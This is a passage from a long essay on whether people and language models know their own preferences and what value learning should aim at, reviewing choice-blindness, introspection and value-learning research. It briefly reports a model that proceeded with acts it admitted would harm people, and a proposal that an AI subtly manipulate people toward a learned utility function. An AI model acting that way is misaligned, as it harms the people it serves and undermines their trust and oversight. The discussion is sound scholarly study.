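Many people gave fluent reasons for a choice they had not made, whether or not they noticed it wasn't theirs, so fluency is not evidence that an explanation is true. *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) links confident false explanations to weakly supported decisions. If that is right, people's explanations of their firmest preferences should be more trustworthy than their explanations of a close choice between two strangers' faces.

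### Coming to prefer what one rejected

False feedback can also change what people choose next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had 40 people choose between the same pairs of faces twice, with swaps only in the first round. People chose the same face again 93 per cent of the time when there had been no swap, but only 57 per cent after a swap. The figure after a swap was 83 per cent when they had detected it and 44 per cent when they had not.

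This design avoids a flaw in older studies of whether choosing something makes people like it more. In those studies, people rated some paintings, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated them again. The gap between the two paintings' ratings usually widened. Chen and Risen showed that the gap also widens when both ratings come before the choice, when the choice can't be the cause. Their explanation assumes that people have stable preferences, which any single rating measures imperfectly. Researchers can then learn from the choice which painting the person had liked slightly more all along. But if people's preferences between the faces had been stable, swapping the photographs should not have affected the second round.

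In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tried the same approach on politics. On a tablet, 140 people marked how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as that the Swedish state should take over elementary schools from local councils. The tablet then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. When people went over their answers with the experimenter, they corrected only half of the false ones. About a week later, their opinions had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among people who had been asked to explain those answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same result. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the false answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

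The effect may not always last. Strandberg and colleagues mention a study by Taya and colleagues in which false feedback changed people's liking for faces in the short term but not a week later. Giving arguments for an opinion may make the change last.

People may not need to be fooled for their opinions to change. Bem and McConnell's students knew that they were arguing against their own opinions, and their opinions still changed. So the political result could hold even if some participants noticed the trick.

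These experiments support the idea that reflection can shape what people value. They also fit Benson-Tilsen's suggestion that people read a purpose into their own past behaviour and then adopt it. But here the past behaviour was fictitious, and the opinions people revised depended on which answers the software had changed. Anyone who holds that people's considered answers decide what they value must either explain why answers produced this way shouldn't count or accept that they do.

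### Prices that follow a random number

People may also make up some preferences on the spot when asked. *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (Schilbach, 2020), an MIT economics lecture, covers a 2003 experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. The researchers turned the last two digits of each student's social security number into a price in dollars and asked whether the student would buy various goods at that price. They then asked for the most the student would pay. Students with higher digits offered more.

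Yet the prices made sense in relation to one another. Nearly all the students would pay more for the better of two wines, whatever their digits. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec called this pattern coherent arbitrariness.

A price expresses a preference between a good and some amount of cash. Suppose a student would pay at most $12 for a bottle after thinking about a low number and $25 after thinking about a high one. Then there is no settled answer to whether she would rather have the bottle or $18, although she would definitely prefer a better bottle to a worse one. We couldn't tell from her answers which of her preferences were settled unless somebody varied the question.

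The original experiment may exaggerate how arbitrary prices are. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues repeated a version of it in 2012 and found that the starting number had only very weak effects.

### A hundred choices between homes

Most of these experiments were designed to find mistakes, but the five studies in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) were designed to measure how much people get right. They included 1,144 people in the United States, of whom 723 made choices and 421 acted as observers.

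In the first two studies, each person made 100 choices, each between two imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. In the third study, people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had picked. Afterwards, people reported how much each attribute had mattered to them.

The researchers worked out from the choices how much each attribute had actually mattered. In the standard model, a home's value is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉, where each x is the home's score on one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.415 to her. One that scores 0.3 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen is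 worth 0.405, so she narrowly prefers the first.

Many people take shortcuts instead. They may judge the homes by a single attribute, count every attribute they care about equally, or note which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. Someone who counted size and kitchen equally would choose the second home, which would score 1.2 against 0.7. Because the methods lead to different choices, a computer can estimate from 100 choices which method and weights fit a person best. Only 40 per cent of people used the standard method. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, which probably made some accurate reports look wrong.

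Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between each person's nine reported weights and nine fitted weights. They also checked whether people had correctly identified their own method.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation, everyone | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
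| Each person's three most important attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who identified their method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row leaves out people who used a single attribute, because someone who looked only at size could score a perfect 1 just by saying so. About half of the people choosing homes relied on just one attribute, compared with 15 per cent of those choosing films, but leaving them out lowers the averages only a little. The third row addresses the concern that people scored well merely because they knew which attributes they had ignored.

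People knew much less about their method. They were right two or three times as often as the roughly 17 per cent expected from guessing, but most still got it wrong.

The results for weights surprised the experts. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average they expected a correlation of 0.44, and only three of them said 0.80. Their average prediction for the choice method was 36 per cent, almost exactly right.

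Individuals varied widely around the averages, with some people's reports nearly perfect and others' worse than chance. The researchers gave everyone a battery of tests, including questionnaires about self-insight, but no test reliably predicted who would be accurate. Someone's confidence that they know themselves well is therefore a poor reason to trust their account.

### Why the observers matter

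People could still give an accurate report just by observing their own behaviour as an outsider would. The intelligent side module in Alexander's robot could learn a good deal about the robot's habits from recordings alone, and a person who has just chosen the larger home 90 times can conclude that size matters to them. To test whether people were doing more than this, Morris and colleagues showed each observer all the choices made by one earlier participant, then asked the observer to estimate that person's weights and method. Observers earned more for better estimates, while the people who had made the choices had no such incentive.

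The people who had made the choices were still more accurate. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. The choosers were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely to identify the method correctly. They therefore passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson set in 1977. Because the study compared individuals, it could detect knowledge that group averages would hide. Researchers have since applied the same approach to language models.

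The observers' scores suggest that people could work out much of this without introspection. The rest might come from other private information, such as the memory of having hated living in a small flat. Morris and colleagues found little sign of this. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background. But the researchers accept that they have not ruled it out. They suggest subtly changing how people choose, perhaps with a visual cue whose effect would be hard to guess, and seeing whether people can report the change.

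The observers also can't rule out that some people know their weights because they chose them. A woman who decides after a few choices to take whichever home is bigger can remember setting her weights, so she doesn't have to detect them. An observer still lacks this knowledge, and for the reflective view it may be just as good as knowledge gained by detecting them. People would then know some of their wants in the way they know their plans.

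These results are consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion about the stockings. Morris and colleagues put every attribute in a labelled table and told people at the start to notice how they were choosing, while Nisbett and Wilson tested influences that hardly anyone would think of. The same woman may know that she cares more about size than kitchens without realising that she tends to favour whichever home is on the right.

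### What the weights leave out

Someone can know how much size matters to them when choosing a flat without knowing their deepest values. Such weights describe what influenced people's choices, whereas the reflective view is about what they endorse. Frankfurt's unwilling addict might accurately report that the drug outweighs everything else when he decides how to spend his wages, but we couldn't tell from his report which desire he wants to act on.

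A weight also doesn't show why someone values an attribute, and the study didn't ask. One tenant may want a large flat so that her children have room to play, and another because she hopes to impress her parents. Both could have the same fitted weights and report them correctly. But the second might stop caring about size once she noticed why she wanted it.

The researchers point out further limits. Real choices are seldom laid out in tables, and people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when nobody has labelled it. When choosing colleagues or friends, people may have a motive not to know which biases influence them. The participants also described choices they had already made, so the results don't show how well people can predict what they will want. A value learner would often need such predictions.

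It's hard to say what would count as an accurate report of a person's deep values. Nobody makes a hundred choices between careers or ways of raising a child, so researchers can't use such choices to estimate how much weight people give each consideration and then compare those estimates with what people say.

### Can people be wrong if there is no right answer?

Evidence that people misjudge what they want may seem to support the idea that they have definite goals. If someone is wrong about what they want, then apparently there is a fact for them to be wrong about.

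This works in some of the experiments. When someone in the home study says traffic mattered most to her, but her choices hardly depended on it, there is a fact about how much traffic affected her choices, and she is wrong about it. But a goal reductionist can accept this, because the weights fitted to her choices only summarise how she chose.

Other mistakes were not about wants. The shoppers who praised the right-hand stockings were wrong about the stockings' quality and about why they chose them. But they all presumably wanted good stockings, and nothing in the experiment suggests they were wrong about that.

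When what people say conflicts with what they do, it's possible that neither is right, because they may have no settled preference to be right about. A student who names a price of $12 today and $25 tomorrow may have no true price. Asking her a third time would produce another price that depends on the question.

The result with swapped faces is harder to classify. Without a swap, people chose the same face again 93 per cent of the time, so most of them had a fairly stable preference. After an undetected swap, 44 per cent went back to their original choice, which is close to chance. Everyone may have become indifferent, or about half may have kept their preference while the rest reversed it. Either way, the first choice was probably not arbitrary. A preference can be definite and still easy to change, so evidence that preferences are fragile does not by itself show that they are indeterminate.

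The claim that someone was wrong about what they wanted is most reasonable when several independent signs support it. Suppose a man says he wants promotion, but he is miserable after each one, envies friends with quieter jobs, and keeps forgetting to apply for the next post. If he also agrees, on reflection, that he never wanted the career, then the claim that he was mistaken explains a good deal. It would be a weaker explanation if his agreement depended on who had raised the subject, as opinions in the political experiment depended on which answers the software had moved.

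The signs are clearest for everyday wants, where people choose often and soon find out how they like the result. Suppose a retired lawyer decides that she never really wanted to practise law. Her friends can compare this with what she did and said at thirty, but that record may fit two stories equally well: she never wanted the career, or she wanted it and then changed. If nothing else about her at thirty favours either story, calling her younger self mistaken is one way of describing her life, and she could say instead that she changed, without getting any fact wrong.

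## Do language models know their own preferences?

Language models also produce answers when asked what they want. If self-report separates people from thermostats, it matters whether those answers are accurate. This is easier to test in models than in people, because researchers can train a preference into a model and then check whether its answers describe that preference.

### A hundred shoppers with random tastes

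In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Their method was similar to that of the study of people choosing homes, and Adam Morris, who had led that study, was on their team. They made up 100 shoppers, each of whom always chose between two things of the same kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each shopper's options always differed on the same five attributes, and the researchers gave each shopper a random weight from −100 to 100 for each one. The shoppers chose by the same kind of weighted sum as in the study of homes, except that a negative weight meant wanting less of something, so Macbeth might prefer low ceilings.

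The researchers trained both models on 50 choices by each shopper, 5,000 in all, without stating the weights. They then had the models make new choices for each shopper and worked out the weights the models were using. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine choosing as each shopper and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

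The models couldn't have got the answers from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They couldn't have looked at their own choices either, because those were in other conversations. As a check, the researchers asked the original models, which had not learned the shoppers' tastes, the same questions.

| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
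|---|---|---|
| Original models, guessing | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New shoppers, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New shoppers, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

To train the models in self-report, the researchers gave them the correct weights for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half. The resulting correlations come close to the 0.80 that people reached when choosing homes, although those people had received no such training.

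The last two rows cover 100 new shoppers whose tastes the researchers had not trained into the models. Plunkett and colleagues call these tastes the models' native preferences. The improvement suggests that the models had learned something more general than reciting weights from their training. But the starting figures of 0.46 and 0.40 are weak evidence of self-knowledge. A model that expects most people to like quiet hotels will choose quiet hotels and say that quiet matters, even if it knows nothing about how it chooses.

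### Whose preferences were they?

The models were describing characters' preferences, such as Macbeth's taste in flats. They may have known and followed those preferences without sharing them, just as a woman who has shopped for her father for years may know exactly how he trades price against flavour and choose accordingly. Even the native preferences were the models' ideas about what a character would like, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer.

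The team has since run similar experiments in which the model chose for itself, with similar results, so the characters were not essential. But it is still unclear what "itself" refers to. Goldstein and Levinstein suggested that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own desires. If so, the agent that reported the weights was different from the one that made the choices, though both ran on the same network.

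There is evidence that models have some lasting preferences when they aren't playing a character. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they had picked. The models chose the shorter version more often when the task was dull, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all of them most liked the questions that the researchers had designed to elicit what models write when they are free to write anything. More capable models had more consistent preferences, with fewer cases of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

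These preferences are more plausibly a model's own than Macbeth's are. But Wang and colleagues did not test whether the models could describe the pattern in their choices.

### Does the report come from the preference?

A model's description of itself can be accurate without depending on what it describes. Betley and others trained models on examples of risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although no example had described them that way. The researchers pointed out that the training might have produced the risk-taking and the description separately.

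Morris and Plunkett (2025) argued in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that this problem affects most experiments of this kind, including their own. They compared it to a man who correctly says he is relying on a mental shortcut, but only because he has read that people generally do. He would say the same even if he weren't using the shortcut. Similarly, a model may have learned a fixed description of itself that will be wrong in any situation the description doesn't cover.

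In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models know things about themselves that outsiders can't learn from their behaviour. They trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second letter or whether they would choose the option that makes more money. They also trained other models to predict the first model's answers from the same data. Llama 3.1 70B was right about itself 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, was right about Llama only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6 per cent of the time.

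The advantage disappeared on some tasks. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?", and models could not predict features of long answers, such as the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may silently work out a short answer and then report its second letter, but could not work out a whole story this way. This process would reveal the model's choice but not the reasons for it, which Plunkett and colleagues were studying.

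In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) give the best evidence that a model's report can come from the preference itself. They repeated the shopping experiment on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, and tested the models at several points during training. Partway through, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter model correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to describe its preferences accurately only after it had learned to act on them, and nobody had trained it to describe them. If each training example had separately taught both the choice and the description, the two should have improved together.

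A network processes its input in layers, one after another, and the researchers then looked for the layers that mattered most for choosing and for reporting. Reporting relied most on layer 38 of 64, both in models that reported accurately and in those that reported badly. Choosing relied most on the same layer in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the others. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a preference stored too late in the network can't reach the part that puts it into words. Results from a smaller model fit this explanation. It couldn't report its preferences when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but it did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

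They also switched on only the parts of each model that mattered most for one task and measured how much of its performance on the other task returned. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same amount of performance. This is good evidence that the accurate models used the same stored information to choose and to report.

The method works on groups of models and can't establish whether a particular model's report is trustworthy. Some models that reported accurately showed little overlap between the two tasks, so they may have been right for the wrong reasons. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well, but their reports were negatively correlated with their choices, and the researchers don't know why.

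### What the critics want to see

Critics accept that models sometimes describe themselves correctly, but many doubt that this is introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that introspection requires a model to have access to its own states that a third party could not match with the same amount of computation. One model they discuss could apparently report its "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. But it was judging by the style of the text it had just written, which any reader could do.

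Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no special access in another test. When a model judged whether sentences were grammatical, its answers matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. The researchers also warn that a model may predict itself best simply because models differ. Binder and colleagues had tested their pairs of models in both directions, which shows that one model wasn't just the better predictor, but each may still learn its own habits more easily.

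Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) add a stricter condition in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, which is that the model must represent its own inner states as inner states. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its internal activity passed a threshold. It would detect tampering reliably, but under this condition it would not count as monitoring itself.

Morris and Plunkett considered whether their objection applied to the best-known experiment on the subject. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude that a researcher might inject a "thought", then sometimes added a pattern of activity that stood for a concept, such as writing in capitals. Claude sometimes noticed the injections and seldom reported one when there was none. Morris and Plunkett thought their objection did not apply, because a pattern that stands for capital letters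 has nothing to do with being injected. A commenter replied that the pattern might make the model more inclined to talk about capitals, and that saying "yes" would let it do so. Lindsey then changed the instructions so that a model that said "no" could also talk about a concept of its choice, and the results were similar.

Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injections too. Even when the models could answer that the prompt was responsible, they couldn't distinguish prompts from injections. They seem to have detected only that something was unusual, rather than that someone had altered their internal activity. Singh and colleagues could not test the version of Claude that Lindsey used, which might have done better.

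Other researchers have found similar limits. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald found that models could notice a disturbance in their activity without reliably identifying the concept behind it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues disturbed a model's activity at one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6 per cent of the time. But even in a network with random, untrained weights, a simple classifier found the disturbed sentence 37 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Finding a disturbance need not take any general ability to look inward, because the disturbance leaves such an obvious trace.

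None of this undermines the main finding about the shoppers. Atkinson and colleagues reproduced it in the largest Qwen3 model and in a Gemma model of similar size, but not in smaller models. Singh and colleagues agree that the original study had strong controls, and object only that the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves. So large enough models can learn to report their trained preferences accurately, but we don't know whether they do it by inspecting their own states.

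The reflective view may not require language models to know their preferences by monitoring their inner states. Some philosophers think people usually answer questions about their own minds by thinking about the world. For example, a woman looks at the clouds to answer whether she believes it will rain, and thinks about the larger flat to answer whether she wants it. If people do work this way, a strict requirement of inner monitoring would disqualify them as well as the models.

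### Do models act on what they report?

How closely a model's stated values match its choices depends heavily on which answers it is allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy or truthfulness, mattered more, and compared the answers with the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When one large Llama model had to pick a side every time, its stated ranking of 16 values correlated at about 0.2 with the ranking implied by its choices. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its firmer preferences counted.

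When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, and they declined so often that few choices were left to compare. Mahajan and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the preferences were indeterminate and that forced choices had hidden it. This is plausible for the dilemmas, which supplied details, but less convincing for the abstract questions, because a person with firm values might also say that whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on the situation.

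Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a different problem when models estimate what a person would pay for something. If a model says that someone would pay $300 for one flight and $200 for another, it should also say that they would pay $100 to switch from the worse to the better. Six models gave conflicting answers that no single utility function could fit, whereas the students whose prices followed their social security numbers still priced items in a sensible order.

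Mahajan and colleagues also added each model's stated ranking to its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and the Claude models' choices moved further away. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that a model often went ahead with an act that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people.

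### What the reflective view could say about such models

A defender of the reflective view could accept that these models have definite wants, at least when shopping on Macbeth's behalf. But Qwen3's training record suggests that the ability to report those wants doesn't make them definite. Partway through training, the model already chose by fairly definite preference weights that it could barely describe. When it later learned to describe them, its choices changed only a little.

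The defender could reply that a report matters only where behaviour fits more than one explanation, and that the shopping choices left little ambiguity. For a better test, researchers could train a model to choose between hotels where the newer hotel was always quieter, so that its choices fitted a preference for quiet and a preference for newness equally well. They could ask the model which mattered, then have it choose between an old, quiet hotel and a new, noisy one. If its answer predicted its choice better than an outsider could, the report would contain information that its past choices did not. Even so, the model might only be reporting a tendency that its training had already fixed.

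The defender could instead require that reports guide action. In the shopping experiments they couldn't, because the models reported and chose in separate conversations. Many models would do badly on this requirement, as the dilemmas suggest, but so would Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The requirement is also too easy to meet. A property website might display how much weight it gives to price and size, and reorder the flats whenever someone moves a slider. The displayed weights fully determine the order, but the website never evaluates whether those weights are right.

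This suggests that the agent must also care about the answer. That requirement would exclude the website, and the robot that describes its ideals and then goes back to shooting at blue. Caring might consist in what an agent does when its words and actions conflict. A woman who learns that she praises honesty but lies every week may change her habits, or admit that honesty matters less to her than she thought. When GPT-4o's reports didn't match its choices, the researchers noticed the gap and trained it to do better. A model that looked for such gaps without prompting and tried to close them would come much closer to what people do.

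Engineers might be able to train a model to behave this way, and a goal reductionist could describe that behaviour as one more part of the model's policy. A defender who wants to exclude that model as well could say that caring requires feeling. The experiments on preferences can't settle whether a model feels anything, and Wang and colleagues deliberately set the question aside. It is also hard to see how a feeling would determine which of two accounts of someone's wants is right, since people can care for years about what they really want from life and still find that two answers fit equally well.

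## What value learning should aim at on each view

An AI will sometimes have to act for someone whose behaviour and answers fit two different accounts of what they want. Researchers working on aligning AI with human values rarely say what the AI should do in that case, because they rarely say what values are. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences in place of values, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation.

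These figures are rough, because pairs of readers agreed only about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values. The sample also came from papers citing four well-known works on training AI with human feedback, so preferences were bound to be prominent. One of the 94 papers explicitly defended setting aside the question of what values are, arguing that researchers can align a superhuman AI well enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving the philosophy of human values. Whether that is right depends on how much the AI has to learn.

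### Ambitious and modest aims

In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah describes the most demanding version of value learning. The AI learns a utility function from human behaviour, one that captures what people care about so well that an AI could maximise it far more capably than any person and still make the world better for people. Modest value learning aims only to learn enough for a particular job, or enough to avoid what people plainly don't want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that a single reward function can work for jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort.

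Shah tests whether the ambitious aim makes sense by imagining an AI with unlimited computing power and data. It can put a person in any simulated situation, with false memories of how they got there, and watch what they do. Even then, a ranking of possible futures must exist for the AI to learn, and that ranking must cover futures unlike anything the person has known. As Christiano pointed out, the AI also needs a correct account of people's mistakes, or it will repeat them.

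Wei Dai objected that someone with different life experiences would be a different person with different values, so the simulations would not all be evidence about the same values. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now, keeping their real memories and adding false ones only from that point on. But he agreed that if values depend this heavily on experience, the search for a person's true utility function will probably fail.

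Shah argued that anyone who accepts that courses of action can be ranked from best to worst has accepted that a utility function exists. Another commenter replied that much of the ranking would consist of hard judgement calls, which people would always worry about getting wrong by a standard they couldn't properly describe. Shah thought that there is, in principle, a best way to make those calls. The three views of goals disagree about what could make one way the best.

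Steiner began his work on value learning hoping to extract something like a utility function that engineers could plug into any AI. He explains in *The AI is the model* that he gave up because people care about how long things last and how they change, so the function would have to score whole histories of the world and would be too large to build. The part of the AI that makes plans would instead have to keep querying the part that models people, and the two would become intertwined during training.

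This is a good reason not to expect a separate module for human values, but a weaker reason to doubt that people have definite values. A table of the best move in every chess position would also be too large to build, yet there is a fact about which moves win.

### If goals belong to an observer's model

Suppose Nina eats a bag of crisps most evenings and says she wants to eat well. Her doctor offers her a drug that would remove the conflict by ending her craving. A second drug would remove it just as effectively by making her stop caring about her diet. She asks an AI assistant what to do. The assistant can't settle the matter from her behaviour, because by the planner-reward theorem it fits both a woman who wants crisps and gets them and a woman who wants to eat well and keeps failing.

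On Steiner's view, people have no true wants for the AI to find, so it may have to learn from them how they model people. A commenter on Armstrong's work who shared this outlook said the challenge had only ever been to make a best effort to model people as they want to be modelled, not to reach their actual preferences.

People use more than one model of themselves. When Steiner says he likes dancing, he is thinking of his day as a series of activities, such as playing computer games or taking the bus. When he says he likes the taste of sugar, he is thinking of brief sensations. Nina's liking for crisps fits the model made of sensations, and her wish to eat well fits a model made of larger parts of her life. An AI could learn that people usually use the model with larger parts when a decision will affect them for years, and it would then favour the drug that ends the craving.

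But suppose the AI had learned from Nina's relatives, who see her love of crisps as part of who she is and her worries about food as something she picked up from magazines. It might then favour the second drug, or no drug. Neither AI would have missed a fact about Nina. In *Goodhart*, Steiner argues that several first-person stories can be acceptable models of one brain, and that a learner doesn't have to treat them as rival guesses about the truth.

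If a learner gives a weight of 0.6 to the story in which Nina really wants to eat well and 0.4 to the other, further evidence may therefore never settle the weights. The learner then needs a rule for acting on both stories at once.

An AI can be misaligned with people even if there is no fact about what they want overall, just as a man with no hair is bald even though no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. An AI that poisoned Nina would be misaligned on every acceptable interpretation of her. One critic was therefore wrong to infer that, without a fact about what people want overall, there is no fact about whether an AI is aligned with them, and so no alignment problem. Steiner's view does mean that two well-designed learners could reach different answers, and that people would have to choose between them on other grounds.

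### If goals are states inside the agent

A goal realist would have the AI study Nina's brain. The AI would need an account of how brains produce choices and a rule for which brain states count as values. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) proposes both. Sotala borrows the distinction in reinforcement learning between reward, which arrives now, and value, the reward one can expect from now on. He suggests that people form concepts that group situations by the rewards they have led to, and that these concepts become associated with good or bad feelings. On his account, human values are the concepts that people have come to value in this way.

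The feelings spread much as value does in a learning machine. A person who was attacked on a certain street may come to dread the street itself. Someone who fears snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, then grow anxious whenever somebody might suggest one.

Sotala argues that a learner needs to know why people have their preferences in order to extend them to new situations. American law once gave landowners everything above their land, with no height limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The change presumably seemed reasonable because landowners lost little and everyone gained a new way to travel. A learner that knew only that people preferred ownership without a height limit could not have worked out that they would find the change reasonable.

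Sotala has to choose whether his rule should follow the brain's system for wanting or its system for liking. He mainly counts liking, because wanting something without liking it seems closer to a compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. If Nina craves crisps but barely enjoys them, his rule favours ending the craving. If she loves them and feels only mild guilt when she thinks of a healthy diet, the same rule could favour the second drug, which would remove the guilt and leave the pleasure. Many people would find that conclusion wrong, but they couldn't use a brain scan to decide whether to reject it or keep the rule.

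The AI might also be able to change the states it is supposed to learn from. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, starts from the argument that a system learns by measuring its errors against some standard, so if it learns a goal, it must be judging that goal by a further standard, which is then its real final goal. A value learner can avoid this problem by keeping one fixed goal and revising its beliefs about what the goal requires. In an example Petersen borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI has to promote whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope.

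Petersen warns that such a system may drift towards whichever interpretation of its goal is easiest to satisfy, a fault he calls "thinkful wishing". For example, pleasing Nina after she has taken the second drug is easier than keeping her on a good diet. The designers could prevent this by specifying that her values before the drug are the ones that count, which is a sensible rule but not one they would have found in her brain.

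### Assembling a utility function from pieces

Armstrong showed that behaviour cannot identify a person's values without normative assumptions, and then drew up a research programme that states its assumptions openly. It starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons someone makes in their own mind between two situations that differ in one respect. Examples are wishing to be rich rather than poor, and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of being mugged. Armstrong's central assumption is that these comparisons are the person's preferences. He says that nothing in the universe compels anyone to define preferences this way. But because the comparisons happen inside the brain, they can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour.

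The AI would collect partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, since long ones can create new preferences. It would weight each preference by its strength, group similar ones, extend them to cover all possible worlds and add them up. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, and these would raise or lower the weights of the others. The result would be a single utility function for one person at one time. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences.

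Suppose Nina's desire for tonight's crisps has a weight of 3 and her concern for her health a weight of 2, so the desire outweighs the concern by 1. But she also wishes that cravings had less influence on her. If this wish halves the weight of the craving, to 1.5, her concern for her health outweighs it by 0.5. If the wish reduces the weight by only a fifth, to 2.4, the craving still outweighs her concern by 0.4. There may be nothing in Nina's mind that determines the size of the reduction. Armstrong grants that his procedure involves many such choices and hopes they won't matter much, as long as every version avoids disaster. That is reasonable for a decision about crisps, but less reassuring when an AI will use the resulting function to reshape the world.

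Wei Dai asked how the AI could extend a preference to all possible worlds. He values positive conscious experiences, but he can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one, and he doubted that standard machine learning could work it out. Armstrong agreed that current methods couldn't do this, but he thought the difficulty lay in an earlier step, connecting a person's concepts to the world. Wei Dai's robot had the same problem with its flat grid of coloured cells.

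People might also reject the finished function. Armstrong expects that people will almost inevitably disagree when an AI tells them what they really prefer, partly because they dislike being told. He suggested involving them in building the function, and added that if it seemed safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people towards it. A commenter replied that anyone who found out would trust the AI less and rebel more. Also, if the AI may manipulate Nina until she agrees, her agreement is no longer evidence that it understood her.

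### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx argues that a learner wouldn't have to ask everyone about everything, which would take too long. People want many things because they expect them to lead to other things, so an AI that knows some of a person's values can work out others. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid the flu, but a standard learner might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding.

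He writes the value of an outcome o as V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ). Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth for its own sake, and each Impact term is the difference the outcome makes to the expected value of some other outcome xᵢ. Suppose Miriam counts having the flu as −100 and not having it as 0, and thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. Her expected loss is 10 without the vaccine and 4 with it, so the vaccine is worth 6 to her. If she learns that it doesn't work against this year's strain, its value falls to 0. A learner that had attached a reward to vaccination itself would still book appointments for it.

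Under this method, Nina's reasons matter. If she wants to eat well to avoid the heart disease that killed her father, the AI can infer that she would also value a blood-pressure treatment she has never heard of, and that the second drug would be bad for her by her own standards. If she wants to eat well only so that her sister stops criticising her, neither inference holds. A utility function that only ranks her options would omit these reasons.

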